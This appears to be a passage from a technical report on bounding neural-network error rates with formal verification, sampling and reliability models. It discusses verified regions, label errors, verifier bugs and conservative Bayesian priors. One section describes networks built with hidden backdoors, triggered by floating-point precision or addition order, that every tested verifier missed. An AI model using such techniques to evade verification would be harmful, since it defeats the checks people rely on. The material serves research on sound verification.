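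The team can avoid this problem by splitting the data and finalizing the region before it draws the inputs for estimating $p$ and the outside error. It can also compare several candidate regions on the unlabelled inputs if it divides $\alpha$ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates and 100,000 unlabelled inputs, this raises the limit on the outside mass only from 10.2% to 10.3%. The labelled tests should then come from a fresh draw, because the team has already used the first one to choose the region.

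### When the operating distribution changes

A proof depends on the weights, so it still holds when the operating distribution changes, as long as the correct answer for each input stays the same. The estimate of $p$ no longer holds, because the share of inputs inside the verified region can change. For example, if a detector moves to a snowier area or a new camera produces darker images, more inputs fall outside that region.

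Other probabilistic guarantees have the same limitation. *ProCerDCL* (2026) describes a method for bounding how often a compiler's optimisations change a network's predictions. Each guarantee holds only for the input distribution chosen for it. When the method samples small changes around an input, even using a different radius gives a different distribution.

A verified region makes part of any change in the operating distribution easy to monitor. The team can check whether each live input falls inside the region and track the share that falls outside, without labels. If the region covers 90% of the distribution, more than 130 of 1,000 independent inputs will fall outside it in only about one in a thousand such batches. If the outside share rose from 10% to 20%, the first batch after the rise would almost certainly exceed 130.

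When the share of inputs outside the verified region changes, the new bound on the true error rate depends on whether the mix of those inputs has changed too. In the earlier example, the error rate on inputs outside the region was at most 0.368%. If their share doubles to 20% but their mix stays the same, the bound on the true error rate roughly doubles, to 0.074%. If the mix has also changed, the old tests no longer bound the error rate outside the region, and the proof shows only that the true error rate is at most 20%.

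The mix of inputs outside the region can also change while the share stays at 10%, for instance if night scenes replace foggy ones. Counting inputs would not reveal this change, even if the network failed on every night scene. To detect such failures, the team has to keep labelling a random sample of the live inputs outside the region.

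## Whether a verified region is free of error

The bounds in the last three sections assume zero loss throughout the verified region, but a verifier normally proves only that the network gives the same answer everywhere in it. Walker and Lomuscio describe verification as checking whether the network gives a correctly classified input's label to every nearby input. This check doesn't establish the correct labels of those nearby inputs.

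### From a constant answer to a correct one

A proof of constant output is also a proof of zero loss if three further conditions hold:

- The label at the centre of the region is correct.
- Every other input in the region that can occur in operation has the same correct label.
- Each input has only one correct label.

If a training label is wrong and the network has learned it, the verifier can certify the wrong answer for a whole box. If specialists split 99 to 1 over a kind of blurred scan, and the correct labels split in the same proportion, any network is wrong on at least 1% of such scans, even if it gives them all the same label.

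In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested the second condition on MNIST digits. They used a classifier with a robustness certificate for 87% of the test images. Each certificate is a proof that the classifier keeps giving the image its test label as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.4 of the brightness range.

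One of the researchers edited 50 random test images by hand, within that limit, to make them look like other digits. For 88% of the edited images, at least 70% of the human evaluators agreed on a new label. The classifier agreed with the humans on only 12%. An automated method moved each image towards the most similar training image of another digit. It changed the human label less often, and the classifier agreed with the humans on 63% of its images. The proof is mathematically correct in all these cases, but the ball around a picture of one digit contains recognisable pictures of another.

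A radius of 0.4 is also close to the largest that anyone could certify. An image with every pixel at half brightness lies within 0.5 of every possible image, so no classifier that labels a 3 and a 5 differently can keep its answer constant within 0.5 of both.

The error rate depends on how often such images occur. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain their altered images, because its digits are centred, straightened and reduced to near black and white. Yang and colleagues found that every MNIST test image differed by at least 0.812 in some pixel from every training image of another digit, so a ball of radius 0.4 around a training image contains no test image of another digit. On MNIST, the certified balls may therefore be free of error in practice, even though the correct label changes inside them. A scanner that reads faint or smudged handwriting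 would produce greyer images, and we can't tell from MNIST how many of those would be mislabelled.

No general measure of distance can ensure that every image in a verified region has the same correct label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as solving the classification task, because a program could use such a distance to classify any image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Regions built from a physical disturbance, such as thickening fog or fading daylight, are more likely to have a constant label, at least until the object disappears from view.

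Geng and colleagues use activation patterns to define the regions they verify, and these regions can contain errors. If a badly written 7 follows the pattern verified for the digit 1, it falls inside the region, and the proof guarantees that the network misclassifies it as a 1.

### What wrong labels cost

Let $\eta$ be the share of the verified region's mass on which the proved answer is wrong. The true error is then

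$$R = p\,\eta+(1-p)\,R_{\text{out}}$$

If a region has mass 0.9 and 1,000 tests outside it produce no failures, the second term is at most 0.030% at 95% confidence, and the first term can easily be larger.

| Share wrong inside ($\eta$) | First term | Bound on the true error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.030% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.009% | 0.039% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.09% | 0.12% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.9% | 0.93% |

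The team obtained its bound by assuming that there were no wrong labels. One wrong label per thousand inputs adds three times that much error. If $\eta$ is above 0.3%, the true error is at least about 0.27%, nine times the reported bound.

Auditing the region by labelling some random inputs inside it can't, on its own, preserve the advantage of the proof. Suppose a team divides 1,000 tests between the inside and the outside of the region, and assumes nothing about $\eta$. However the team divides them, a network with an error rate of 0.299% in both places has a 5% chance of passing them all. So no division can support an upper bound below 0.299% at 95% confidence, and the team would get that same bound from an ordinary sample of 1,000 tests with no proof.

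Auditing $\eta$ closely enough also takes many tests. If the team splits the 5% failure probability evenly between the two terms, it needs about 11,000 failure-free tests inside the region to bring the first term down to 0.030%. Together with the 1,000 tests outside, these give a bound of 0.067%, whereas about 12,000 ordinary tests would give a tighter bound of 0.025%.

The case for a very small $\eta$ therefore has to come mainly from knowledge of the task, such as a physical law that fixes the correct answer. A small audit can still catch gross mistakes. One hundred tests inside the region have a 99.4% chance of revealing at least one error if $\eta$ is 5%, but only about a 10% chance if $\eta$ is 0.1%.

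If labellers mislabel one image in 200, an audit of 11,000 images will produce about 55 apparent failures even if the network makes no errors in the region. Experts can re-examine these disagreements, but if they review nothing else, they will miss any image on which the labeller and the network made the same mistake.

If the team retrains the network and proves the same answers on the same boxes, the old audit still applies. For a fixed region and a fixed answer, $\eta$ depends on the correct labels and the operating distribution, not on the weights. The audit doesn't carry over for regions defined by activation patterns, because retraining changes which inputs follow the pattern.

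### Outputs that are numbers

A network that estimates a distance or an angle is almost never exactly right, so its loss is zero only if the requirement allows some tolerance. Even with a tolerance, proving that the output stays within a narrow range doesn't show that the range contains the true value. For example, a network that always outputs 50 metres would pass every robustness check, regardless of the true distance.

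Let $f(x)$ be the true value and $c$ the centre of the region. Going from the output at $x$ to the truth at $x$ by way of the centre gives

$$|h(x)-f(x)|\ \le\ |h(x)-h(c)|+|h(c)-f(c)|+|f(c)-f(x)|$$

A verifier can bound the first term, and a measurement at the centre gives the second. Bounding the third requires a limit on how fast the true distance varies. Suppose the output changes by at most 2 metres across the region, the error at the centre is 1 metre, and the true distance changes by at most 3 metres. The error is then at most 6 metres throughout the region, which is within a tolerance of 10 metres.

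Such a limit is realistic when the inputs are physical quantities such as speed and altitude. Finding one for images is much harder, because moving a distant car by tens of metres may change only a few pixels. If a trusted reference function already computes the right answer, as in some aircraft systems, a verifier can compare the network with it directly.

If the proof shows only that a graded loss is at most $c_0$ in the region, the same reasoning gives $R\le p\,c_0+(1-p)R_{\text{out}}$.

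### Using a simulator to supply the truth

Nobody can write a formula for "all images that contain a pedestrian". Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, in *CAMUS*, avoid the problem by bringing the simulator into the proof. A simulator $g$ turns a configuration $s$, which lists such things as the number and positions of pedestrians, into an image $g(s)$. The correct answer is part of $s$, so nobody has to label the image. For a perception network $h$ that should recover the configuration, the property to prove is

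$$\|s-h(g(s))\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every configuration } s$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. They suggest keeping perception separate from the part that chooses a driving action, so that a change in traffic rules would require a new proof only for the second part.

Their experiment used black-and-white images of 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 pixels, with single white pixels as obstacles. The network had to order a change of direction whenever an obstacle appeared in the bottom half of the image. The solver Z3 proved that the network never misses one, in 0.04 seconds for the smallest images and 434 seconds for the largest. The other three solvers failed on the largest size. By the paper's count, there are only 19,650 possible images of that size, so the researchers could have checked them all more quickly by running the network on each one.

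Inside the simulated world, a proof like this leaves no doubt about labels, and $\eta$ is zero. This result is hard to transfer to a camera because a real photograph almost never matches a rendered image pixel for pixel. A region made up only of rendered images therefore has practically no probability mass under the real operating distribution. Girard-Satabin and colleagues require the simulator to be realistic and to cover sufficiently diverse situations, but the proof establishes neither. They leave a general way to describe a realistic simulator to a solver for future work.

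### Learned descriptions and monitored ranges

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues examined a network developed by Audi that takes real camera images of the road and outputs the next point to drive to and the car's orientation. Among other properties, they wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

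A second, small network, trained on images that people had labelled, represents the condition "the road bends to the right". This characteriser takes the values of neurons near the output of the main network and returns yes or no. The verifier searches for neuron values at which the characteriser returns yes and the main network steers far left. It analyses only the last few layers, which makes verifying a large network manageable.

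If the verifier allows every neuron value, it finds counterexamples from images no camera would produce. Cheng and colleagues therefore restrict the search to the ranges observed in the training data. For example, if a neuron's values all lay between −0.1 and 0.6, the verifier searches only that interval. In operation, a monitor checks each image and raises a warning when a neuron's value falls outside its range. Separate ranges for each neuron were often too loose, so Cheng and colleagues sometimes also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons' values.

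With these restrictions, they proved that the network never steers far left on a right-hand bend, though the proof depends on the monitor and on the characteriser being right. They could not prove that it never steers straight ahead on such a bend. For other descriptions, such as traffic in the adjacent lanes, the characteriser did little better than chance, probably because the last layers no longer contain that information.

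The basic method assumes that the characteriser classifies every possible image correctly. Without this assumption, there is some probability $\gamma$ that the road bends right and the characteriser outputs no. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the guarantee then holds only with probability $1-\gamma$, provided the network is also safe on the training images that the characteriser misses.

The result is still useful for estimating an error rate. The verified region can be defined as all images for which the characteriser outputs yes and the neuron values stay within their ranges. The proof shows that the network never steers far left on these images, whichever way the road actually bends. If the only error of interest is steering far left on a right-hand bend, then $\eta$ is zero even when the characteriser is wrong. Images of right-hand bends that the characteriser misses fall outside the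 region, where ordinary tests can measure the error rate.

The same applies to other hazards where only one type of error is dangerous. A proof that a train's detector reports "obstacle" throughout a region rules out missed obstacles there, whatever the images show. If the detector is instead proven to always report "clear", whether it misses any obstacles still depends on the correct labels, and most images on an open track are clear.

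As with activation patterns, a team can estimate $p$ for such a region without labels, here by running both networks. It can also predict roughly how often the monitor will trigger. The probability that a new value exceeds the largest of $n$ earlier independent values is at most $1/(n+1)$, and so is the probability that it falls below the smallest. If the team sets ranges for 100 neurons using 10,000 fresh images from the operating distribution, the chance that a new image falls outside at least one range is at most 200 in 10,001, or about 2%, averaged over possible samples. This bound doesn't apply to ranges taken from the training images, because those images shaped the network. It also doesn't apply when the road changes, and Cheng and colleagues took their data from one stretch of the German A9 motorway.

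### The network that runs is not quite the network in the proof

Most verifiers model a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the results. In single-precision arithmetic, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ comes to 0 when calculated from left to right, and in double precision it comes to 1. The result also depends on the order of the additions, which can vary with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

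*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that floating-point rounding can invalidate verifiers' guarantees.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit these differences. They added backdoors to a digit classifier, each made of a few neurons that detect the numerical precision or the order of additions and switch the network to wrong answers. One such network, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, scored 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten. All eight verifiers they tested missed both the backdoor triggered by precision and the hardest of those triggered by the order of additions.

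An attacker built these networks. Murray (2026) tested whether rounding also matters without an attacker in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. He examined a certifier that calculates a limit on how fast a network's scores can change as the input moves. For three normally trained image classifiers, he searched the neighbourhood of every certified test image for another image that the running network classifies differently. He found none at the standard radii. He found false certificates for specially constructed inputs, but only at radii of about two millionths or less.

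Murray then added very large numbers inside the networks and subtracted them at the output, which barely changes the exact calculation but magnifies the rounding error. The search now refuted 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates on the three datasets, while test accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. These percentages are not values of $\eta$, because a single counterexample refutes a certificate even if that image would almost never occur in operation.

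For an honestly trained network, rounding probably adds little to $\eta$, though a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the rate is as low as one in a billion. The team should still run its audit on the deployed system, because almost any test there would expose a network that gets 99.89% of its answers wrong, whatever the verifier had proved.

A proof can also account for rounding. Murray's own method bounds how much rounding can change the scores anywhere in the ball, and certifies an input only if the margin is large enough that rounding can't change the answer. For the small "clear" or "obstacle" network in the first section, interval arithmetic proved that the score is at least 1.5 in the smallest box, so rounding that changes the score by less than 1.5 can't change the answer there. According to Szász and colleagues, interval methods are sound for the deployed network if its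 order of operations is fixed and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules.

Quantisation, which stores weights and intermediate values as low-precision numbers, can make this easier. Szász and colleagues note that fixed-point arithmetic allows a bounded rounding error. But a team that quantises a verified network produces a different network, so it must either verify the quantised version or show that the conversion changes the scores by less than the proved margin.

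Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues observe in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that few verification methods cover the whole pipeline, particularly data processing. A camera system, for example, may crop, shrink and compress an image before the network receives it. To estimate $p$ correctly, the team should process inputs with the deployed software before checking whether they fall in the region. Preprocessing can also make the correct label impossible to determine. If shrinking the image erases a distant pedestrian, an occupied road and an empty one can produce the same network input, and the network must be wrong about one of them.

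### Faults in the verifier

A verifier is a complicated program, and its code may have errors even if the mathematics behind it is sound. In the 2023 round of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, the team behind the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in one set. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *SoundnessBench* that this result was later found to be unsound because of issues with an external solver. Nobody had found a counterexample to any of those problems, so comparing the competitors' answers could not expose the mistake.

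Zhou and colleagues therefore built problems with known answers. They trained networks to make a mistake at a chosen point and to resist attack everywhere else nearby, then discarded the cases in which a stronger attack still found an error. The 26 networks contain 206 hidden counterexamples, and any verifier that reports a proof for one of those cases must be wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in the well-known verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the organisers included a version of the benchmark in that year's competition.

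Tools that analyse a network's program code, including its exact rounding, have had similar problems. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that half the software verifiers tested gave a notable number of incorrect verdicts. Developers have since fixed most or all of these errors in most of the leading tools, partly because the benchmark exposed them.

A verifier can pass such a benchmark and still have faults, because the benchmark contains only the kinds of problem its designers thought of. Some verifiers produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, so the team doesn't have to trust the verifier's search. Zhou and colleagues note that this option is so far limited to a specific verifier. A team using another one can run a second, independently written verifier on the same region and count only the boxes that both can prove, although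 faults in an external solver may affect both verifiers if they both use it.

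## Reliability models that combine proofs with operating experience

The bounds so far treat a proof as certain. But the correct label may change inside a verified region, and verifiers have bugs, so an assessor may trust a proof without being sure of it. Reliability engineers have two kinds of model that allow for this doubt. One divides the inputs into many small cells and estimates an error rate for each. The other turns the proof into a prior probability that the system never or almost never fails, and updates that probability as the system operates without failures.

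### Adding up error rates cell by cell

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, proposed the cell model. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended it to robots. Both estimate the probability of misclassification per input, which is another name for the true error $R$ of a classifier. If $m$ cells cover the input space without overlapping, then

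$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i\,\lambda_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that an operating input falls in cell $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the error rate inside that cell. The identity $R=(1-p)R_{\text{out}}$ is the case with two cells, one of them free of errors.

Each cell must be small enough that all inputs in it have the same correct label. To choose the size, the researchers measure the smallest distance between two data points with different labels and make the sides of the cells slightly shorter than that. Their main example is a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points in a unit square into two classes. The smallest such distance is 0.004013, so they use squares with sides of 0.004, which gives 62,500 cells.

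This distance shrinks as more points are collected near the boundary between the classes. In a denser artificial dataset it is only 0.002. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend remeasuring it as data come in. If a cell contains points with different labels, they set its error rate to 1.

To estimate $p_i$, they use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each data point and adds up the bumps. To estimate $\lambda_i$, they run the network on random points in the cell and count the wrong answers. A proof can replace this sampling. If a verifier proves that the network is right throughout the cell, $\lambda_i$ is zero. If it proves this for only part of the cell, and inputs are spread evenly within the cell, $\lambda_i$ is at most the unproved share. (Both papers give the proved share as the bound, evidently by mistake.) A partial proof is of little use for images, though,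 because with 784 pixels, a proved box nine tenths as wide as the cell fills only about $10^{-36}$ of it. None of the case studies below used proofs.

Each estimate has a mean and a variance. If all the estimates are independent, they combine as

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\sum_i\mathbb{E}[p_i]\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i]$$

$$\mathbb{V}[R]=\sum_i\Big(\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[p_i]+\mathbb{E}[p_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[\lambda_i]+\mathbb{V}[p_i]\,\mathbb{V}[\lambda_i]\Big)$$

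The upper limit at 97.5% confidence is the mean plus 1.96 standard deviations.

Neighbouring cells are not independent. The bumps in the Siemens example have a width parameter of 0.2, fifty times the side of a cell, so a chance surplus of data points in one place raises $p_i$ for thousands of cells. If the errors in 100 equally uncertain cells rise and fall together, the standard deviation of their sum is ten times what the formula gives. Dong and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify and say they assume it mainly to keep the mathematics tractable.

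### Results of the case studies

The table shows the results from Zhao and colleagues.

| Dataset | Test error | Estimated $R$ | Upper limit, 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Artificial, sparse | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Artificial, dense | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 3.65% | not given |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.4% | not given |

The upper limits are suspiciously close to the estimates. For the Siemens challenge, the published variance is 0.000004, so the standard deviation is 0.002 and the upper limit should be about 0.88%. The published limits match the estimates plus 1.96 times the variance, which suggests that either the calculation used the variance in place of the standard deviation or the column labelled as variance holds standard deviations.

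Even 0.88% is less than half the test error. If the test points come from the operating distribution, the test error is an unbiased estimate of the same $R$, so the two figures should roughly agree. The researchers attribute the gap to the network's robustness. A more likely explanation is that the model labels each cell that contains no data with the answer the network gives most often there, so a network that is wrong throughout such a cell gets an error rate of zero in that cell.

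To justify this, Dong and colleagues assume that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. But a network usually gives a single answer across such a small cell, so it is either right everywhere in the cell or wrong everywhere. Assuming that it beats guessing is therefore close to assuming that it is right. They call the assumption strong and suggest paying people to label regions where the network may do very badly.

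For images, there are far too many cells to check them all. Zhao and colleagues first trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them, and estimated the operating distribution over those numbers (eight for MNIST, sixteen for CIFAR-10). They then checked only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At their reported speeds, this takes about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10. In each cell, they took sample images and measured the network's error rate in a small ball of pixel changes around each one.

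The estimate for CIFAR-10 is nearly three times the test error. New images almost never fall inside balls like these, so the estimate mostly reflects how random pixel noise affects the network, which may be useful to know but isn't the error rate in use.

Dong and colleagues pick balls around data points at random and weight each ball by its estimated probability. If the data already follow the operating distribution, this counts frequency twice. Suppose 90% of images are of a common type and 10% are of a rare type, and both types are equally spread out. The common type appears nine times as often in the sample and also gets nine times the weight, so the rare type gets 1.2% of the total weight instead of 10%. A network that fails on all rare images and no others would therefore appear to have an error rate of 1.2%.

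They also compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the estimated probability of misclassification. A customer who chose the network with the lower estimate would therefore get the one that makes almost twice as many mistakes on ordinary images.

Two case studies used robots. In the first, an underwater vehicle in a simulated water tank had to recognise six objects, such as a pipe and an oil barrel, and adversarial training again improved the estimate. In the second, a real wheeled robot had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced its average precision, a standard score for object detectors, from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that losing so much accuracy can make a network less reliable overall.

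They are open about what remains unsolved:

- how to learn the distribution of high-dimensional inputs from sparse data
- how to find the correct labels without asking people
- how inputs are distributed within a small region
- how to estimate the rate of very rare failures there
- how to choose a few regions out of a vast number without bias

An ordinary random test set estimates the error rate as rigorously as the cell model and with weaker assumptions, although the cell model's developers doubt that any other reliability model for machine learning does so. The test set needs independent, correctly labelled draws from the operating distribution, but no density estimate or assumptions about cells. The cell model makes more sense for a system with only a few inputs, where a team can check every cell and take the correct answers from a trusted calculation.

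### The probability of perfection

Using proof as prior confidence grew out of work on nuclear safety. Britain's Sizewell B power station has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many to plausibly claim that it has no faults, so it only had to meet a target of at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

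It would be wrong to multiply the two failure rates, because a demand that is difficult for one system is often difficult for the other. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, replace the second failure rate with the probability that the simple system is imperfect. They call a system perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it operates. The pair can fail only if the complex system fails on a demand and the simple one is imperfect. Whether the simple one is imperfect doesn't depend on which demand arrives, so these two probabilities can be multiplied:

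$$\Pr(\text{both fail})\ \le\ p_A\times p_B$$

Here $p_A$ is the failure rate of the complex system and $p_B$ is the probability that the simple one is imperfect. If $p_A$ is one in 1,000 and $p_B$ is 10%, the pair fails on at most one demand in 10,000.

A given system is either perfect or not, so Littlewood and Rushby interpret $p_B$ as the share of imperfect programs among all those that comparable development methods might have produced for the same task. Formal proof is one kind of evidence that can make $p_B$ small. Rushby writes in his slides *Reliability of Monitored Systems* that the more verification and validation a program has had, the more likely it is to be perfect.

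Later work updates this probability using operating experience. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, models how it changes as a program runs without failing, but only for software simple enough to be "possibly perfect". *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, also by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, considers a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", with a failure rate that is tiny but not zero.

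### The worst case after failure-free tests

An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible error rate before testing. Assessors rarely know this much, and a convenient choice, such as treating all error rates as equally likely, adds information they don't have. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only part of the prior and assumes the worst about the rest.

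Suppose an assessor believes with probability $\theta$ that the system never fails, so that $R=0$, and claims nothing more. The system then passes $n$ independent tests. A system with error rate $R$ does this with probability $(1-R)^n$. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that $R$ is at most some bound $b$ is now

$$\Pr(R\le b\mid n\text{ passes})=\frac{A}{A+B}$$

where $A$ is the prior probability that $R$ is at most $b$, with each possible error rate weighted by its chance of passing, and $B$ is the same for error rates above $b$.

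$A$ is at least $\theta$, because a perfect system always passes. $B$ is at most $(1-\theta)(1-b)^n$, because error rates above $b$ have a prior probability of at most $1-\theta$, and a system with such a rate passes with probability below $(1-b)^n$. Therefore

$$\Pr(R\le b\mid n\text{ passes})\ \ge\ \frac{\theta}{\theta+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

The worst prior puts all the remaining probability just above $b$, where a system that violates the claim is most likely to pass. For $\theta=0.9$, $b=0.001$ and $n=1{,}000$, the posterior probability that the claim holds is then $0.9/(0.9+0.1\times0.368)=0.961$.

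Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, derive a more general version for self-driving cars. The assessor believes with probability $\theta$ that $R$ is at most a small number $\varepsilon$, which need not be zero. In the worst case it is exactly $\varepsilon$, so for any $b$ above $\varepsilon$ the bound becomes

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

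With $\varepsilon=0$, this is the formula above. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the result in the example falls from 0.961 to 0.957. If $b$ is below $\varepsilon$, no number of tests gives any confidence, since the assessor has no grounds to believe the error rate is lower than $\varepsilon$.

The formula also reproduces their published figures. With $\theta=0.9$ and $\varepsilon$ set to one hundredth of human drivers' fatality rate, it takes 69 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. The requirement was 275 million miles in a widely cited RAND Corporation study, which used no prior. With $\theta=0.1$, however, the formula gives 476 million.

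The next table gives the failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence that the error rate is at most one in a thousand, with $\varepsilon=0$.

| Prior probability of perfection | Tests |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 747 |
| 0.5 | 2,943 |
| 0.1 | 5,140 |
| No prior, exact binomial bound | 2,995 |

The prior reduces the number of tests needed only if $\theta$ is above about 0.49. The 95% confidence in the last row describes how reliable the procedure is over repeated samples, whereas in the other rows it is a degree of belief about one system and is only as well justified as the choice of $\theta$. If an assessor chooses $\theta = 0.9$ when the evidence supports only 0.5, the justified confidence after 747 tests is 68% instead of 95%.

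A single failure reduces confidence far more here than in an ordinary test, because it shows that the system isn't perfect and the probability assigned to $R=0$ drops to zero. In the driving study, Zhao and colleagues avoid this by assuming a floor of $10^{-15}$ fatalities per mile, since a tyre or an engine can fail whatever the software does. Showing a rate of $4.12\times10^{-9}$ with their prior takes about 186 million miles without a fatality, but 3.9 billion miles if there is one. The second figure depends on the floor, and without a floor no mileage would be enough after a fatality.

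The prior doesn't carry over fully to a new version of the software or a new city either. Suppose a car has passed its 69 million miles and the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the original needed, because the strong prior belief applied only to the original version.

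### Whether a perception network can have a high prior

Zhao and colleagues justify the value of 0.9 in the driving study by assuming that the car has safety backups that don't use machine learning and are simple enough to verify. The same prior is much harder to defend for the network itself. Bensalem and colleagues, including Zhao, write that failures of machine-learning models are too easy to find for a perfect or possibly perfect model to seem likely in a real application. Most perception networks make some errors in testing, as every network in the case studies above did, and one genuine error on an operating input rules out $R=0$.

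Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, defend the idea that a network could be "possibly perfect", in the sense that it makes only unavoidable errors. They count errors that come from ambiguous labels as unavoidable, and separate them from errors due to the architecture and the training. As support, they cite research showing that training can find the best possible weights for the training examples. But a network with no training errors can still be wrong on new inputs, so this research gives little reason to raise $\theta$.

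Their other suggestion is more practical and uses formal verification directly. They set $\varepsilon$ to $1-p$, the upper bound on the true error that follows from the proof alone, and let $\theta$ be the assessor's confidence that the verifier is sound and the labels are constant. (They call $\varepsilon$ a lower bound on the error, but their inequality makes it an upper bound.) A high $\theta$ is much easier to justify here, because the assessor only needs to be confident that the proof is right.

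Someone still has to estimate $\theta$, the probability that the system is free of safety faults. In the driving study, Zhao and colleagues would start with similar systems that developers had proved fault-free in a similar way, and find the share that turned out to be so after long operation. They would then lower that figure to be prudent. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*, by Strigini, Wright and others, also draws on the record of earlier systems. A high value needs a long record. Even if past systems count as independent draws from the same process, it takes 29 perfect ones in a row to show with 95% confidence that $\theta$ is at least 0.9. Operation also can't confirm that any of those systems was perfect, because a system that hasn't failed yet may still contain a fault.

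For neural networks, Zhao and colleagues expect to need expert judgement and past experience, such as a repository of networks developed in similar ways. They reply to critics that every safety case depends on confidence in its evidence, whether or not anyone quantifies it. That is true, but it does not justify a confidence of 0.9 for a network that has already failed some of its tests.

A high prior probability of perfection is easier to defend for a simple backup, such as an independent braking system. By Littlewood and Rushby's product, a backup with a 10% chance of being imperfect cuts the rate of missed obstacles at least tenfold. But the braking system would need to be simple enough to justify a claim of perfection, and that claim has to cover its sensors and signal processing as well as its decision rule.

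### Comparison with a known mass

Suppose a network passes 1,000 tests and a verified region has mass 0.9. These are the upper limits on its error rate at 95% confidence, with $\theta=0.9$ wherever there is a prior.

| Evidence | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tests only | 0.299% |
| Ordinary tests, prior belief that the network is perfect | 0.075% |
| Ordinary tests, prior belief that the error rate is at most 10% | 10.1% |
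| Tests outside the region, mass known, no errors inside | 0.030% |

The third row shows the result Zhao and colleagues would get from the verified region, and it is far worse than the result without a proof. The worst-case prior allows the error rate to be exactly 10%, even though a network with that error rate would almost never pass 1,000 tests. Reducing the proof to a single number also discards the information about where the tests fell. This kind of prior therefore helps only if the unverified mass is smaller than the error rate the team wants to show.

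The methods also have different requirements. The known-mass bound requires a region with no errors, labelled tests from outside it, and a count of how often inputs fall inside it. The cell model requires the probability of each cell, its correct label and the distribution of inputs within it, but it doesn't require an error-free region. Conservative Bayesian inference requires no model of the operating distribution if its evidence comes from real operation, but conditions must stay the same, someone must notice every failure, and the result depends on $\theta$.

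A team could combine the known-mass bound with a prior by applying $\theta$ only to the claim that the verified region is free of errors. The audit in the last section needed about 11,000 failure-free tests inside the region to show with 97.5% confidence that errors there make up at most 0.030% of all inputs. With a prior belief of 0.9 that the region has no errors, about 4,400 tests are enough. Tests outside the region would still bound the error there without a prior, so failures in those tests would raise the bound but would not refute the belief about the region.

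## Generalisation bounds from robustness, stability and agreement between models

Most of the methods so far need a region where the network makes no errors, which is hard to establish because a verifier has no access to the correct labels. Other verified properties can also support a claim about the error rate. Researchers have studied whether the loss barely changes within small cells of inputs, whether training would produce nearly the same network if one example were different, and whether separately trained networks give nearly the same outputs. The first two properties lead to bounds on the gap between the true error and the training error, but the third only provides a way to choose among the networks.

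### Loss that varies little within a cell

Suppose a team divides all possible pairs of input and correct output into $K$ cells before it sees any data. If the network's loss varies by at most $\varepsilon$ within each cell, the loss on the training examples in a cell gives the loss everywhere else in that cell to within $\varepsilon$. Xu and Mannor turned this idea into a bound in 2012. As Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, restate it, with confidence $1-\delta$

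$$R\ \le\ \hat R_S+\varepsilon(S)+C\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\hat R_S$ is the error on the $n$ training examples, $C$ is the largest possible loss, and $\varepsilon(S)$ is a limit on the difference in loss between a training example and any other point in its cell. Xu and Mannor call a training procedure robust if the differences stay within this limit for every possible training set $S$.

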